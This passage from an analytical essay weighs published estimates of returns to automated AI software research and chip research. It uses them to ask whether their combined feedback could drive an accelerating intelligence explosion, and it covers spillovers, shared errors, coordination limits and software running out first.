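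Epoch AI gives its chess estimate of 0.83 more weight than its medians for four other fields, all above one, because chess has the best data. Some of the other estimates also measure the wrong kind of progress for the loop. The computer vision estimate, for example, measures the computing needed to train a model, which does not directly show how many AI researchers a company could run.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r_s above one. They consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for limited computing for experiments.

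Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from Epoch AI's computer vision estimate and adjust it in five steps.

| Step | r_s after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
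| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as the easier gains run out | 1.2 |

The fifth figure, 1.7, comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when the model's capability was held fixed, which excludes methods that help only on larger hardware. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply 3 by 9/16. They choose a range for r_s of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of their median to three times it, and estimate about a 60% chance that r_s exceeds one.

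More recent estimates are no more decisive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above one, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. The paper warns that these values may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and may have caused some of the progress.

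In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also calculate returns from inputs at AI laboratories, giving computing about two thirds of the weight in research. Software improved at a rate of about 1.1 a year, while computing grew at 1.3 and research labour at 0.85. The weighted input therefore grew at about 1.15, which gives returns of 0.96 if both inputs grow together. If only labour grows, returns are a third of that, about 0.32.

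### How much chips have to contribute

With r_s at 1.2, the software loop accelerates without help from chips. If r_s is below one, chips have to make up the difference. Because better software adds thinking but no test wafers, r_h is the historical r for chips multiplied by the cognitive share, as in the Cobb–Douglas case. The table gives the smallest cognitive share that would be enough for acceleration, using the GPU estimate of 5.2 and the lower value of 2.8, obtained by crediting part of past progress to production.

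| Software estimate | r_s | r_h required | Share required if r is 5.2 | Share required if r is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, labour alone | 0.32 | 0.68 | 13% | 24% |
| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% | 21% |
| Eth and Davidson, low end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| Epoch AI, chess | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3% | 6% |
| Davidson and Houlden, median | 1.2 | None | None | None |

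Without software, the required shares would be 19% and 36%, so even a pessimistic software estimate lowers the required share by about a third. This matters mainly if chip returns are much lower than usually estimated, since the 60% share that Forethought assumes is enough in every row.

The software and chip values also have to measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the research it can do, including the benefit of more capable models. Forethought's chip value of 4 includes that benefit too, so it is the one to add, and the sum is 5.2. The sum matches the GPU estimate only by coincidence.

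The simple sum may understate how much chips help software. Better chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden's r_s assumes that computing for experiments is fixed. Their median settings give thinking and computing equal weight in software research. A 1% improvement in chips then raises software research by a full 1%, because it increases both inputs, while a 1% improvement in software raises it by only 0.5%. On a steady path:

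growth of S = r_s · (growth of S) + 2 · r_s · (growth of A)

With r_s at 0.5, software grows twice as fast as chips, and labour three times as fast. The loops then accelerate if r_h exceeds one third, compared with one half under the sum rule. This lower threshold no longer applies if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, as Whitfill and Wu suspect, because better chips would then not let a laboratory run more experiments.

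### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three kinds by how much of that work AI has to take over.

| Kind | Loops involved | Rough chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 50% |
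| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | 90% |

In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. More chips then run more AI systems, which design better robots. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, this loop is exactly at the self-acceleration threshold even without better technology. Any improvement in robots, chips or software would push it above the threshold. Scarcer raw materials would slow the loop, though Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They estimate about an 80% chance that the production loop would accelerate by itself.

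They expect companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI laboratories can produce the training data from their own work. Chip research would be harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI laboratories, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it also requires advanced robots.

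Like the 65% for chip technology alone, these probabilities leave out regulation and other human constraints, such as conflict. They also concern only whether progress accelerates after automation. An explosion could happen without acceleration if replacing people with AI made progress much faster and the pace then stayed constant.

Davidson and colleagues do not calculate the 75% from the separate probabilities. If the 50% for software and the 65% for chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one loop would accelerate alone would be 82.5%. Cases in which only the sum exceeds one would raise it further. A figure as low as 75% makes sense only if the two loops tend to fail together, which they expect. For example, if extra intelligence does little for research, all three loops are weak.

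### Spillovers between research sectors

The sum rule comes from a 2024 presentation of work by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. In the growth model that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026, sectors of the economy form an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. These spillovers make up the technological loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output leads to more research, and the two loops together have to overcome diminishing returns.

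A two-sector example shows why spillovers matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to enough research for a further a% improvement in software and b% in chips. A 1% improvement in chips likewise leads to c% in software and d% in chips. If a and d are both below one, the two sectors accelerate together when:

b · c > (1 − a) · (1 − d)

The left side measures the strength of the feedback from software to chips and back. The right side measures how far the two sectors are from sustaining themselves. In the simple model, a and c both equal r_s and b and d both equal r_h, so the condition reduces to r_s + r_h > 1.

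With r_s at 0.5 and r_h at 0.6, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2, so progress accelerates. Suppose that AI companies keep their best models to themselves and chip companies get only half the benefit of better software. This halves b, and the left side falls to 0.15. Progress then no longer accelerates, even though r_s and r_h still add up to 1.1. The sum rule therefore assumes that software improvements benefit NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML as much as the AI companies that make them.

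Spillovers also help explain how only 5% automation outside software could be enough in the 2026 model's simulation. That much automation gives chip research an r_h of 0.26, and the chess estimate is 0.83. Both are below one, but they add up to 1.09.

Cunningham and colleagues use a model with a single research sector, and they list separate sectors for software, hardware and data among the extensions still to be made.

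### Errors that affect both values

Davidson and Houlden's software estimate, r_s, and Forethought's chip estimate both include a doubling for more capable models, an assumption based on the same earlier work by Davidson.

If greater capability added no value, Forethought's chip value would fall from 4 to 2. The software value would fall further, from 1.2 to 0.3, because Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2 includes only half a doubling from lower running costs and would drop to 0.5. The sum would still be 2.3. But if the cognitive share in chip research were also only 30%, and production accounted for part of past progress, r_h would be about 0.6 and the sum about 0.9. Lowering the chip value but leaving software at 1.2 would give 1.8 and make the sum look comfortably above the threshold when it isn't.

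Because of such shared errors, both very fast acceleration and no acceleration are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

### Limits on using more researchers

Both loops also depend on organising a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research input or the technology for coordinating it. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another.

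If this coordinating technology improves at least as fast as research input, the usual threshold applies. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technology the research is improving, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely, however large r_s + r_h is. Trammell thinks coordination has rarely been the main bottleneck, so the problem would not show up in historical estimates of r. Hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology improves.

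Dividing AI labour between software and chips is less of a problem. If each always gets half, progress starts more slowly in both fields, but the threshold is the same. A division that changes over time does matter. Davidson and colleagues expect anyone trying to speed up AI to start with software, where results come soonest, and move on to chip design as the software gains run out. While nearly all the labour goes to software, chips contribute little to the loop, and r_s alone determines whether progress accelerates.

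### Software may run out first

The largest problem with adding the two values is that Ord's generation time is much longer for chips than for software. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes much longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Building new factories takes several years.

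Davidson and Houlden model how far software might get in the meantime. They assume that software improves eight times as fast as before once AI takes over the research, which means doubling about every 11 days. They also assume that r_s falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place between a 10⁶-fold and a 10¹⁶-fold improvement away. The next table uses their median settings and a limit near the middle of that range, 10¹⁰-fold.

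The last three columns add r_h to r_s for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. All three start from the GPU estimate of 5.2 and a cognitive share of 60%. They assume that better software increases the amount of thinking in chip research while the supply of physical experiments stays fixed.

| Time since automation | Improvement in software | r_s | Sum if σ = 1 | Sum if σ = 0.8 | Sum if σ = 0.5 |
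|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 months | 1,000-fold | 0.84 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 9 months | 1 million-fold | 0.47 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 19 months | 30 million-fold | 0.29 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At the recent pace, chip price-performance would double about once in those 19 months. By then r_s is down to 0.29, so the chip loop needs an r_h of at least 0.71.

If σ is 1, r_h is still about 3.1 and the chip loop can easily continue the acceleration. If σ is 0.8 or lower, it can't, because the software loop has already supplied so much thinking that chip research is limited almost entirely by experiments, and more thinking barely helps. The sum was 4.3 at the start in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell these outcomes apart in advance.

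These figures depend on the settings chosen, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers. If software improved more slowly or were further from its limits, the two loops would overlap for longer. Better chips could also make new kinds of software practical, which would revive software research and raise r_s again. And if robots could build laboratories as well as chip factories, the supply of experiments would grow, so extra thinking would again speed up chip research.
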